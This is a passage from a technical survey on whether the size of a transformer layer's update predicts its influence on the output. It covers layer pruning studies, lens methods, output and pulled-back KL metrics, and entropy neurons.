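Part of the failure comes from differences between tasks. Angular change was nearly the same on every dataset, while the measured drop in performance varied widely. Removing OLMo's layer 14 lowered performance by about 41% on mathematics problems and about 1% on coding problems. The correlation includes each layer once per task, so a score that barely changes across tasks can't account for the variation between them. I expect angular change to correlate better with each layer's average drop over the ten datasets,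 though its prediction for OLMo's layer 16 would still be badly wrong.

The weak correlations seem to conflict with angular change's fairly good record in pruning. Hinostroza and colleagues' pruning results show the same conflict. They deleted a quarter of Llama-3-8B, recomputing each score after every deletion, and averaged accuracy over eight benchmarks. In one version, they chose which layers to delete separately for each benchmark, using its training data. In the other, they chose the layers once, using a mixture of data from all eight.

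| How the layers were chosen | Chosen per benchmark | Chosen once for all |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Measured loss of accuracy | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Angular change | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Divergence between output distributions | 57.4 | 55.4 |
| Perplexity after deletion | 54.9 | 47.1 |
| Gradient estimate of the loss | 52.4 | 56.1 |

Angular change performed worse than measured accuracy but better than the other three scores, two of which involve removing each layer and looking at the output. It took about 9 minutes on average, while the accuracy measurements took 4.6 hours.

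Measured accuracy loses its advantage when the data don't match the task. When Hinostroza and colleagues chose layers by measured accuracy on C4, a collection of web text, the average over the eight benchmarks was 50.2, well below the average for angular change. Perplexity was likewise the best guide in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where the outcome was perplexity, but a poor one in Hinostroza and colleagues' experiment, where the outcome was accuracy. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites a consistent finding by Kim and colleagues that the layers that look redundant in Llama and Qwen models can change substantially with the objective used to find them.

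Even a perfect measurement of each layer's individual influence would be an unreliable guide to which layers can be deleted together. In Mistral, Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing one layer could raise or lower the influence of others. On the mathematics problems, deleting at once the eight layers that caused the smallest losses when deleted alone would have left an accuracy of 0.22. Measuring again after each deletion led to a different set of eight and an accuracy of 0.44.

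The score used to choose which layers to remove can affect scientific conclusions as well as the pruned model. Gromov and colleagues took immediate drops in accuracy on GSM8K and HellaSwag as a sign that deeper layers are needed for reasoning. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3-8B, but chose layers by measured accuracy. HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75% after they removed 22% of the layers, and GSM8K accuracy barely fell after they removed two. The comparison isn't exact, because they used a smaller, newer model and removed layers one by one rather than as a block. Even when they used angular change as the score, HellaSwag accuracy fell less abruptly with layers chosen one by one than with the original method.

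### A stronger correlation in two small models

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) measured relative change instead of angular change in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, and found more support for the idea that layers that change the representation more matter more. They studied two hybrid models, which combine ordinary attention with mechanisms that move information between positions using less computation. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 24 layers, of which 18 use a form of attention that needs less computation and six use ordinary attention. Falcon-H1-0.5B has 36 layers, each of which runs attention and a state space model in parallel.

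Whole layers were skipped in Qwen, and one path at a time was zeroed in Falcon. Influence was measured as the average loss of accuracy on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, and relative change was measured on 512 tokens of Wikipedia text. The correlation between relative change and influence was 0.547 in Qwen and 0.265 in Falcon, both statistically significant.

They also tested the logit lens, which converts an intermediate vector into a provisional prediction, by measuring the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the component. This divergence had no detectable correlation with lost accuracy (−0.070 in Qwen and −0.005 in Falcon). In Falcon, the state space path in late layers produced the largest divergences, reaching 32.0 at layer 30, but the largest losses of accuracy came from early layers.

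The results for relative change appear to contradict those of Hinostroza and colleagues. Several differences between the studies could explain this, and the most important may be the treatment of the first layer. In Qwen, the first layer has a relative change of 1.98, while the others average a little over 0.5. Removing this layer causes the second-largest loss of accuracy of any layer. Borobia and colleagues seem to have included it, since their p-value for Qwen is consistent with a calculation using all 24 layers.

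A single point like this can produce most of a correlation. Suppose that among the other 23 layers relative change had a standard deviation of 0.2 and no correlation with lost accuracy. If the first layer's loss were three standard deviations above their average, the correlation over all 24 layers would be about 0.43. These standard deviations are invented, so the example doesn't show that the real correlation is an artefact. But the correlation of 0.547 is weak evidence about the middle layers until someone repeats the calculation without the first layer.

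Another experiment in the same paper shows how unusual the first layer is. Borobia and colleagues removed six random layers from Qwen in each of five runs. Perplexity rose to 204,370 in a run that removed the first layer, and averaged 350 in the runs that kept it. Hinostroza and colleagues excluded the extreme layers at the outset. In Pythia, the first layer's angular change is so much larger than the rest that they gave it a separate colour scale in some charts. Including it would probably have raised their correlation.

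Both choices are defensible, but they suit different questions. The size of a layer's change is good for identifying a first layer that is extreme in both size and influence, but engineers rarely need help with that because they already know to keep the first layer. Ranking the middle layers is harder, and the evidence that size helps there is weak.

Model size could also matter. The hybrids have fewer than a billion parameters, while Mistral has seven billion. Lad and colleagues found that models with more layers withstand deletion better, and if each deletion lowers accuracy only a little, measurement noise will weaken any correlation. But depth can't be the whole explanation, because Falcon has more layers than Pythia, Mistral or OLMo and far fewer parameters, and its correlation falls between Mistral's and Pythia's. No one has run the same test on small and large models from one family.

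The studies also used different outcome measures. Borobia and colleagues averaged two multiple-choice tests, which removes some of the variation between tasks that lowered the correlations in the other study. Their results show how much the choice of measure can matter. Removing all 18 lower-compute attention layers from Qwen left it with an MMLU accuracy of 0.250, and removing the six ordinary attention layers left it with 0.214. Both are close to guessing among four options, so accuracy could not distinguish the two cases, but perplexity rose from 7.6 to 268,337 in the first and to 625 in the second.

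In Falcon, the way the quantities are measured may lower the correlation. Relative change is measured over a whole layer, while each ablation removes only one of the layer's two paths. Both paths therefore have the same relative change, which cannot explain any difference between their effects.

The two studies disagree less than their coefficients suggest. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.19 to 0.78 for Qwen and about 0.04 to 0.47 for Falcon, the latter calculated from 72 points. The Falcon interval contains the values for Pythia, Mistral and OLMo. The formula treats the layers as independent and is unreliable when there are outliers, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. The two studies are compatible with a weak positive relation between size and influence in most models, with a few extreme layers that strengthen or break it.

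### Small late updates and the current prediction

So far, influence has meant lost accuracy or higher perplexity, which doesn't distinguish between the routes an update can take to the output. Csordás and colleagues looked at the routes separately in Llama 3.1 70B, where relative change drops sharply around the middle of the network. They skipped each layer $s$ in turn and compared every later layer's update $u_l$ with the update $\bar{u}_l$ that it wrote after the skip:

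$$\frac{\|u_l - \bar{u}_l\|}{\|u_l\|}.$$

For each pair of layers, they kept the largest value over all positions in ten mathematics problems, because some layers may be needed only occasionally. They measured the effect on predictions as the length of the difference between the two output probability vectors.

Skipping a layer in the first half changed later updates considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. In this model, relative change therefore accurately reflects a layer's influence on later computation, since later layers and later positions hardly use the small updates. But it understates the late layers' influence on the current prediction, for which they were about as important as the early ones.

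If a late update is small relative to the residual stream but still changes the prediction a lot, it probably lies in directions the output is sensitive to. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mostly refines the next-token distribution, and that its layers do this largely independently of one another.

This also helps to explain why, in the pruning results, late layers look nearly useless when measured by multiple-choice accuracy but useful when measured by next-token loss. A model can give less accurate probabilities and still prefer the right option. In Gromov and colleagues' healed models, the next-token loss rose slowly and steadily with the number of deleted layers, while MMLU accuracy stayed level and then collapsed.

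The pattern held in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1, but not in every model. In Qwen 3 32B, relative change doesn't fall in the second half, and the early layers contribute less than the late ones. These early layers hardly build on what the model computed at earlier positions. At around layer 40, the model starts to combine information across positions, and from there on all the earlier computations seem to matter, so the influence of the small early updates appears only much later.

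### Learned weights and causal importance

In an ordinary transformer, every update enters the stream with the same weight, and its size depends on the layer's output. *Attention Residuals* proposed a design in which the model learns the weights. Each sublayer receives a weighted average of earlier vectors, with weights $\alpha_i$ that depend on the input and add up to 1. These weights are another possible measure of importance, because they show how much each sublayer draws on each earlier vector without requiring an intervention.

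Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested whether these weights predict influence. The model had 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers grouped into eight blocks. In 200 artificial examples, it had to recall which value went with a name in a short list, choosing from four options. Javadov divided the sources into four kinds: the embedding, older completed blocks, the most recently completed block, and the current block. Javadov ablated a kind by setting its weights to zero and scaling up the others so that the total stayed at 1. The table compares the average weights at the final token with how much ablation lowered the log-probability of the correct answer.

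| Source | Weight in attention | Loss | Weight in feed-forward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Most recent completed block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

The source with the largest weight did not have the largest effect in either kind of sublayer. The feed-forward sublayers gave the embedding less than half the weight of the current block, but removing the embedding hurt performance five times as much. The most recent completed block received 8% to 10% of the weight, but removing it had no detectable effect.

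Javadov calls this a sharp dissociation, which is a little too strong. The four entries in the table with the largest weights also have the four largest losses, so a large weight does suggest that a source has some effect. But among those four, the loss gets smaller as the weight gets larger.

The test is limited to one small model on one artificial task, where the model was right only 54% of the time. The weights also capture only part of the size of each contribution, because they leave out the length of the vectors they multiply. Scaling up the remaining weights after a removal also disturbs the model. At the average weights, removing the current block from the feed-forward input makes every other source about 2.5 times as strong.

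As a control, Javadov ran an ordinary transformer through the same code with weights fixed by a formula rather than learned, so they carried no information about the input. The current block received an average weight of 0.840 in both the attention and feed-forward sublayers, but the effect of removing it was more than three times as large in the feed-forward sublayers (8.82) as in attention (2.64).

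Averaging over depth hides further differences. In the trained model, almost all of the embedding's effect came from feed-forward sublayers in the first third of the network, where removing it worsened performance by 6.38. Removing it in the middle and final thirds made almost no difference.

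## Measuring a change with the output layer

Length and angle treat all directions of the residual stream alike, even though the output layer is more sensitive to some directions than others. Measures based on the unembedding matrix account for these differences. They capture only an update's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers, so they suit the last layer better than earlier ones.

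### From an update to a change in logits

Write $w_i$ for the unembedding vector of token $i$, and $W$ for the matrix with these vectors as its rows (the transpose of the earlier $W_U$). Leaving normalisation aside for now, the logit of token $i$ is the inner product of $w_i$ with the final vector. An update $u$ therefore changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_i = w_i \cdot u, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Delta z = Wu.$$

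Take a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, with unembedding vectors $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(-1,-1,0)$. If the final vector is $(2, 1.8, 0)$, the logits are 2, 1.8 and −3.8, and the probabilities are 0.549, 0.449 and 0.002. Three updates have these effects:

| Update | Length | Change in logits (A, B, C) | Squared length after centring | KL divergence (nats) | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
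| (0, 0, 10) | 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| (−0.2, 0.2, 0) | 0.28 | −0.2, 0.2, 0 | 0.08 | 0.0199 | B |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0) | 0.28 | 0.2, 0.2, −0.4 | 0.24 | 0.0002 | A |

The first update is 35 times as long as the others but changes no logit, because no token's vector uses the third coordinate.

The softmax cancels any amount added equally to all logits, so a sensible measure first subtracts the average change over the vocabulary. This is the centring in the table. The squared length of what remains is

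$$\sum_i (\Delta z_i - \overline{\Delta z})^2 = n\,u^\top C\,u,$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $C$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with every token counted equally.

This measure correctly gives zero for $(0,0,10)$. But it gives a value three times as large for $(0.2, 0.2, 0)$ as for $(-0.2, 0.2, 0)$, although the KL divergence for $(0.2, 0.2, 0)$ is about 80 times smaller. The largest effect of $(0.2, 0.2, 0)$ is to lower the logit of C, which already had almost no chance of coming next. In a real vocabulary, tens of thousands of tokens are as unlikely as C at any moment, and their logit changes can together make up most of the sum.

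### The causal inner product

The matrix $C$ also appears in the causal inner product, which Park, Choe and Veitch proposed for comparing concepts. They start from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions. For example, the difference between the unembedding vectors of "king" and "queen" might give a direction for gender. But whether two such directions are at right angles depends on the coordinates, the same difficulty Picozzi raised about length.

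Park, Choe and Veitch therefore looked for an inner product that puts two concepts at right angles whenever they can vary independently, as the gender and the language of a word can. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) gives the usual formula. For two differences $a$ and $b$ between unembedding vectors, it is

$$\langle a, b \rangle = a^\top C^{-1} b.$$

According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), this choice is meant to unify three definitions of a linearly represented concept. Under one definition, a concept is linearly represented if a linear probe can measure it. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a vector's entries.

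The formula with $C^{-1}$ is for unembedding vectors and should not be applied to updates as it stands. As *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) explains, the inner product also provides a way to convert a direction among unembedding vectors into one in the stream. The conversion is $u = C^{-1}a$, and substituting it gives

$$a^\top C^{-1} a = u^\top C\, u.$$

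The causal squared length of an update is therefore its squared length after centring, divided by the number of tokens. The two measures rank updates identically and have the same weakness: they count implausible tokens as much as plausible ones. Using $C^{-1}$ on an update by mistake would be worse, because it would give the most weight to directions in which the unembedding vectors hardly vary. In the three-token example, $C^{-1}$ doesn't exist, because the third coordinate is zero for every token.

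### Weighting tokens by their probability

The remedy is to weight each token by the probability the model gives it. The weights follow from the definition of KL divergence. If the logits change by $\Delta z$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \log \sum_i p_i\, e^{\Delta z_i - m}, \qquad m = \sum_i p_i\, \Delta z_i.$$

This is exact. For a small change, $e^x$ is about $1 + x + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2$. The linear terms cancel because $m$ is the average change under $p$, which leaves one plus half the variance inside the logarithm. Since $\log(1 + x)$ is about $x$ when $x$ is small,

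$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, u^\top H u, \qquad H = W^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)\,W.$$

The KL divergence is about half the variance of the logit changes under the model's own probabilities, and $H$ is the output metric. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) derives this form, and *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes $H$ as the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the current prediction. If all tokens were equally likely, $H$ would equal $C$. Another reason the linear term is missing is that the divergence is at its minimum when nothing changes (*Jacobian Scopes*, 2026). Halving a small update therefore cuts its KL divergence to about a quarter.

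In the three-token example, the formula gives 0.0198 nats for $(-0.2, 0.2, 0)$, where the true value is 0.0199. For $(0.2, 0.2, 0)$, it gives 0.0003, where the true value is 0.00025. The sensitivity, $u^\top H u$ divided by the squared length of $u$, is 0.494 in the direction that raises one of A and B and lowers the other, 0.0075 in the direction that raises both, and zero along the third coordinate.

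Language models have the same kind of imbalance on a larger scale. Mabrok points out that the number of directions in which $H$ is not zero can't exceed the width of the stream or one less than the number of tokens in the vocabulary. In practice far fewer matter, because the prediction concentrates on a few plausible tokens, as Wang and colleagues note. If only five tokens have an appreciable chance of coming next, at most four directions matter much for the KL divergence.

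The output metric also meets Picozzi's objection, because a change of coordinates leaves $\Delta z$ as it was.

However, $H$ differs from one text to another. When two tokens are plausible, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, a small change $\delta$ in the difference between their logits gives a KL divergence of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\delta^2$. For $\delta = 0.1$, the divergence is 0.00125 nats at even odds and 0.00005 nats at odds of 99 to 1, so the same update has 25 times less influence where the model is nearly certain.

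### Changes too large for the metric

The formula with $H$ holds only for small changes, and ablations are often large. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) uses the formula to predict the effect of adding a little noise to a hidden state. Deleting part of the state is not a small change, so the paper measures the KL divergence directly in that case.

A further complication is that $H$ changes as the final vector moves. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, study the consequences for steering, which means adding a vector to a representation to change the model's behaviour. In one example, the language model Gemma-3-4B is given a sentence about what it costs taxpayers that breaks off after "to build and". The likely next tokens include "maintain" and "operate", and the aim is to change them to "maintains" and "operates". Adding the direction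 of a linear probe for this change eventually works as the strength increases, but at intermediate strengths much of the probability goes to unrelated tokens such as "to".

Their alternative, dual steering, moves the average unembedding vector $\sum_i p_i w_i$, rather than the final vector, along the probe's direction. In the same example, the probability shifts directly from "maintain" to "maintains". Park and colleagues prove that, among final vectors with a given probe score, dual steering finds the one with the lowest KL divergence from the original prediction, provided such a minimum exists. $H$ is the rate at which the average unembedding vector changes as the final vector moves, so for a small step, dual steering multiplies the probe's direction by the inverse of $H$ and moves the final vector along the result. For a large step, this correction has to change along the way.

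### Adding the final normalisation

The example so far omits the final normalisation, which completely changes the result for the longest update. RMSNorm divides $(2, 1.8, 0)$ by 1.55, and the probabilities become 0.525, 0.462 and 0.013.

The short update $(-0.2, 0.2, 0)$ swaps the first two coordinates, which leaves the divisor unchanged and makes B the top token. The KL divergence is 0.008 nats. The long update $(0, 0, 10)$ raises the divisor to 5.98, which shrinks every logit to about a quarter of its value. The probabilities flatten to 0.426, 0.412 and 0.162. A remains the top token, but the KL divergence is 0.13 nats, sixteen times that of the short update.

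Which update has more influence therefore depends on how influence is measured. The long update produces a larger KL divergence, but only the short one changes the top token. The short update changes the distribution nearly 80 times as much per unit of squared length, but the long one is long enough to change it more in total. A study of many such updates could find that size correlates positively with KL divergence and negatively with changes in the top token.

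The output metric assigns the long update a size of zero, even if it includes the normalisation step. The stream's third coordinate starts at zero, so a small addition there is at right angles to the stream and barely changes its length. The KL divergence therefore grows at first with the fourth power of the update's length, rather than the square. The divergence is 0.0004 nats for $(0,0,1)$ and about 360 times as much for $(0,0,10)$.

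### Entropy neurons

Trained models use this mechanism. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for it in the last feed-forward sublayer, whose neurons can affect the output only through the final normalisation and the unembedding. They searched GPT-2 Small for neurons that write long vectors but change all logits by nearly the same amount. They identified the second property by a low variance of $\Delta z$ across the vocabulary, adjusted for the lengths of the vectors, which is close to the centred measure above.

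They selected six such neurons. The neurons' large weights suggest that they do something useful, since weight decay would otherwise have shrunk those weights. Earlier researchers had named them entropy neurons because changing their activation mostly changes the entropy of the prediction, a measure of how evenly the prediction spreads probability over the tokens.

GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and the singular values of the unembedding matrix measure how strongly the matrix responds to each of 768 directions. These values drop sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th, so the last dozen or so directions hardly affect any logit. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions.

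Stolfo and colleagues then applied mean ablation to each neuron over 25,600 tokens of web text and measured the change in loss. They measured the total effect by letting the final LayerNorm recompute its divisor, and the direct effect by holding the divisor fixed. The two effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed greatly for the entropy neurons, where the direct effect was in some cases only a small fraction of the total.

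The same kind of neuron appeared in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. In LLaMA2 7B, ablating these neurons changed the entropy of the prediction but rarely changed the top token, much as the long update does in the example.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports this account with an ablation of the three strongest of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium, both in the original model and in versions retrained to work without LayerNorm. In the original, ablation changed the entropy far more than the loss. Removing LayerNorm stops these neurons from working, but that doesn't fully explain why the retrained versions are overconfident. With the three neurons ablated, the models' entropies matched at about 2.785, but their losses still differed by about 0.06.

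Entropy neurons seem to help on repeated text. A model that recognises a repetition can become very confident about the next token. Stolfo and colleagues found that entropy neurons lower this confidence, which limits the loss when the repetition ends. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) discusses the related finding that induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated text, causally affect entropy neurons, and suggests that these neurons may help regulate copying from the context.

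For entropy neurons, the raw length of a change indicates its influence better than the logit change does. Anyone who computes direct effects with a fixed normalisation divisor will miss this influence. Including the normalisation step in the metric should help in trained models if their streams, unlike the one in the example, already have a component in the directions these neurons write to. Even a small addition in those directions then changes the stream's length.

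### The logit lens and the tuned lens

For updates further from the output, the main problem is that the unembedding may be the wrong tool for reading them. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate vector as if it were the last one:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = \text{Norm}(h_l)\,W_U.$$

nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* after noticing that intermediate vectors in GPT-2 gave sensible guesses about the next token. The guesses approached the final prediction over the layers and were often close to it well before the end. The blogger offers two reasons why this works at all. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so the model has little cause to change coordinates between layers. Weight decay also favours many small changes over a few large ones. But a model could make the same predictions while rotating its vectors at every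 layer, and then the lens would show nonsense.

Even in GPT-2, the lens misses information that the model has. One test sentence uses the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word ranks low in the lens until the last few layers. The model must have stored some information about the word in a form that the unembedding doesn't turn into a high score.

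The lens is equivalent to zero-ablating every later layer at once, and zero can be an odd replacement value. If the later layers add much the same vector on every text, omitting that vector distorts every reading. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* measures this distortion by averaging the lens's probabilities over many texts and comparing them with the average final probabilities. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits (about 3 nats) at most layers. For comparison, the same measure was 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models tested (160 million and 12 billion parameters). In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the current input token in more than half of the layers.

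Such errors affect any measure of size based on the lens. They may be one reason Borobia and colleagues found no correlation between logit-lens KL divergence and lost accuracy.

The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l).$$

The vector $b_l$ makes up for what later layers add on average, and the matrix $A_l$ translates between the coordinates of layer $l$ and those of the last layer. Belrose and colleagues trained both to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction, without changing the model. The corrected predictions had much lower perplexity and bias. A correction trained for one layer usually worked nearly as well on its neighbours, which suggests that the coordinates change gradually from layer to layer.

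*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) shows the size of the gain most clearly. Lombardo and colleagues trained lenses of this kind for eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families. In models with 32 billion parameters, the lens's top guess after the first layer already matched the model's final choice about 20% of the time, from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. The logit lens's top guess almost never matched the final choice until the last part of the network. The paper divides the layers into three phases by how the directions used by the lens change with depth. Updates write the winning token in a form aligned with the unembedding only in the last phase, which covers the final 21% of layers on average.

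Some of a 20% match rate after one layer could come from a trained map learning which tokens commonly follow the current one. The match rate shows that the information is available at that layer, but not that the model uses it there.

### Whether the tuned lens uses the same directions as the model

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens relies on directions that matter to the model. They searched for the direction whose removal by mean ablation changed the lens's output most, then for the next one at right angles to it, and so on. They also mean-ablated the component along each direction in the model's own stream, ran the later layers, and measured the KL divergence in the final prediction.

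At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but a small one on the model. The reverse did occur, since even the directions with the least influence on the lens changed the model's prediction by at least 0.002 bits.

Part of this correlation probably comes from the size of the changes. If the stream varies a lot along some direction, replacing its component along that direction with the average makes a large change, which tends to affect the outputs of both the lens and the model. Comparing directions using changes of equal length would be a stricter test.

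In a second experiment, Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens's output and the model's output change in the same way. They applied resample ablation to the ten most important directions for the lens at each layer of Pythia 160M. The resulting changes in the two outputs agreed better at later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

If we ignore normalisation, a tuned lens gives a corrected output metric, $A_l^\top H A_l$. The matrix $A_l$ is the same for every text, so it can capture only the average behaviour of the later layers. Carrying $H$ back through those layers would account for the particular text.

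### The prediction direction and the rest of the stream

Another approach picks out a single row of the unembedding matrix. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* uses the vector of the token that the model ends up predicting, and calls it the prediction direction. In eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, it splits the stream into four parts at right angles to one another:

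- P is the component along the prediction direction.
- D covers the directions in which the remainder varies most between prompts, at most 12 of them in the interventions.
- S covers the next most variable directions, at most 16.
- F is everything else, about 99% of the dimensions or more.

The angle between the prediction direction and the directions in which the stream varied most averaged 84 to 87 degrees over depth. It was smaller at the last layer, between about 73 and 82 degrees depending on the prompts. Ranking directions by variance will therefore largely miss the prediction direction. The angles alone are not evidence that training turns variation away from the prediction, because a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically makes an angle of about 87 degrees with a twelve-dimensional subspace.

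The interventions are more informative. The first set changed one part of the stream once, about an eighth of the way through the network, in ten instruction-tuned models.

| Part | Intervention | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| F | Shuffle its coordinates and flip signs at random, keeping its length | 2.8 |
| F | Halve its length | 0.047 |
| D | Rotate at random | 0.052 |

Shuffling F produces about sixty times as much KL divergence as halving it, and the paper concludes that direction matters far more than magnitude. Part of the difference arises because shuffling is a larger change. It changes F by a vector about 1.4 times as long as F, while halving changes it by a vector half as long. If KL divergence grew with the squared length of the change, that alone would make an eightfold difference. Halving F also shrinks most of the stream in proportion, and the next layer's normalisation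 cancels much of that.

F's large effect comes from its thousands of dimensions taken together. Rotating D, which covers only a few directions, changed the prediction slightly more than halving all of F did.

A second experiment rotated one part at every step of text generation, about 70% of the way through the network, and measured how many tokens the model produced before diverging from its original continuation. The average was 1.2 tokens with D rotated, 5.6 with S rotated, and 6.5 with the most variable part of F rotated. Rotating D changed the first token for 64% of prompts. Rotating twelve random dimensions as a control left about 23 tokens unchanged.

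D is at right angles to the unembedding vector of the predicted token, so a score that measured only an update's component along that vector would give zero for any change within D. Yet such changes often replace the predicted token immediately. Guda, who wrote the paper, explains in a summary that the winning token needs a higher logit than every competitor, so its own logit alone doesn't determine whether it wins. Similarly, the update $(0.2, 0.2, 0)$ in the three-token example raises A's logit by 0.2 but also raises B's, so A's probability only goes from 0.5489 to 0.5493.

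The paper also tested whether the model needs an up-to-date F. At each step of generation, it replaced F with its value from the step before, and every continuation diverged by the second token. This is only indirect evidence that the model depends on directions the output ignores. Although F is only weakly aligned with the unembedding in any one direction, it contains almost the whole stream, including parts of the competing tokens' unembedding vectors, and an old F carries information about the wrong position.

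### Direction without length

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, separated direction from length more cleanly. They gave 144 calendar problems, such as which month comes five months after March, to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. At each layer, they averaged the last-token vectors of all prompts with the same predicted month. They then tried to change the answer by turning a prompt's vector to the average direction for another month, without changing its length.

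This worked in roughly the last third of the layers. Changing the direction of the input month's vector in a similar way did not work at any depth, although adding a full difference between two averages at that position had worked in the first two thirds. Changing only the length did not work in any layer for either kind of token.

Haim and McNamee also measured the angle and ordinary distance between pairs of vectors from ordinary text, and compared both with the KL divergence between the resulting predictions. When the vectors came from different tokens, the angle began to correlate with the divergence in late layers, while distance had no stable relation to it at any depth. When both vectors came from full stops, both measures correlated with the divergence, more strongly in deeper layers. Distance may therefore be a reasonable guide when comparing the same token in different contexts,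 but not when comparing different tokens.

They explain the failure of length by writing the logits as $\|h_L\|$ times the logits of a vector of length 1 in the same direction, so that length controls only how sharp the distribution is. But all three models apply RMSNorm before the unembedding. RMSNorm removes the length of $h_L$, so rescaling this vector shouldn't change even the sharpness. The sharpness can still change if a different share of the vector lies in directions the unembedding responds to, and entropy neurons work by reducing that share.

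## Measuring a change through all the later layers

The output metric $H$ measures how much a small change to the final vector alters the prediction. A change at an earlier layer first passes through the remaining layers, which amplify some parts of it and shrink others. If we know how those layers transform small changes on a particular text, we can convert $H$ into a metric for any earlier layer and estimate the total effect of an update there, not just its direct effect.

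### Carrying the output metric back

Let $h$ be the residual stream at some layer, and let $f(h)$ be the vector that reaches the unembedding after all the later layers and the final normalisation. For a small change $d$,

$$f(h + d) \approx f(h) + Jd, \qquad J = \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}.$$

$J$ is the Jacobian, a matrix of the rates at which each coordinate of the final vector moves as each coordinate of $h$ moves. The final vector changes by about $Jd$, so the estimate for the last layer becomes

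$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(Jd)^\top H (Jd) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top G\, d, \qquad G = J^\top H J.$$

$G$ is the pulled-back metric. Wang and colleagues prove that, for smooth layers, the error of this estimate shrinks at least as fast as the cube of the length of $d$, so halving a small change cuts the bound on the error to an eighth.

Each layer adds its update to the stream, so the Jacobian of a single layer is $A_l = I + B_l$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $B_l$ is the derivative of the update. The metric at one layer then follows from the metric at the next:

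$$G_l = A_l^\top\, G_{l+1}\, A_l.$$

If no later layer responded to the change, every $B_l$ would be zero and $G$ would contain only the direct effect. Layers that do respond can stretch or shrink the change, and their effects multiply together. In the three-layer example where the smallest change decided the answer, layer 3 multiplies the first coordinate by 101. The sensitivity along that coordinate is therefore $101^2 = 10{,}201$ times as large just before layer 3 as it is at the end.

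The same formula works for a change at an earlier position in the prompt if $J$ includes the path through attention. But it covers only one prediction, so an update that affects several later predictions needs a separate metric for each. Like $H$, the pulled-back metric gives the same result in any coordinates, so Picozzi's objection to ordinary length doesn't apply to it.

### When length is enough

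Dividing and multiplying by the squared length of $d$ separates size from sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|d\|^2\, s(d), \qquad s(d) = \frac{d^\top G\, d}{\|d\|^2}.$$

The sensitivity $s(d)$ depends only on the direction of $d$. An update three times as long as another has more influence unless the other's direction is more than nine times as sensitive. Ranking updates by length therefore ranks them correctly by influence when their squared lengths differ by larger factors than their sensitivities do.

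Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which makes it possible to calculate how strongly length should correlate with KL divergence. Suppose length and sensitivity vary independently across a set of updates. If the logarithm of squared length has three times the standard deviation of the logarithm of sensitivity, its correlation with the logarithm of KL divergence is 0.95. The correlation falls to 0.71 if the two standard deviations are equal, and to 0.32 if the first is a third of the second.

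Independence is a strong assumption. If long updates tend to lie in directions that have little effect on the output, the correlation can be much lower, or even negative. Something like this may happen in Llama 3.1 70B, where the late layers' updates are small relative to the stream but matter about as much for the current prediction as the early layers' updates.

### What the calculation costs

For a model with vectors of 4,096 entries, $G$ has nearly 17 million entries, and building $J$ first would take thousands of passes through the network for every text. Scoring a single update requires neither matrix. *Prompt Geometry* uses forward-mode automatic differentiation, which carries a small change through the network alongside the ordinary computation and yields the Jacobian-vector product $Jd$ in one pass. Multiplying by the unembedding gives the logit changes $\Delta z$, and then

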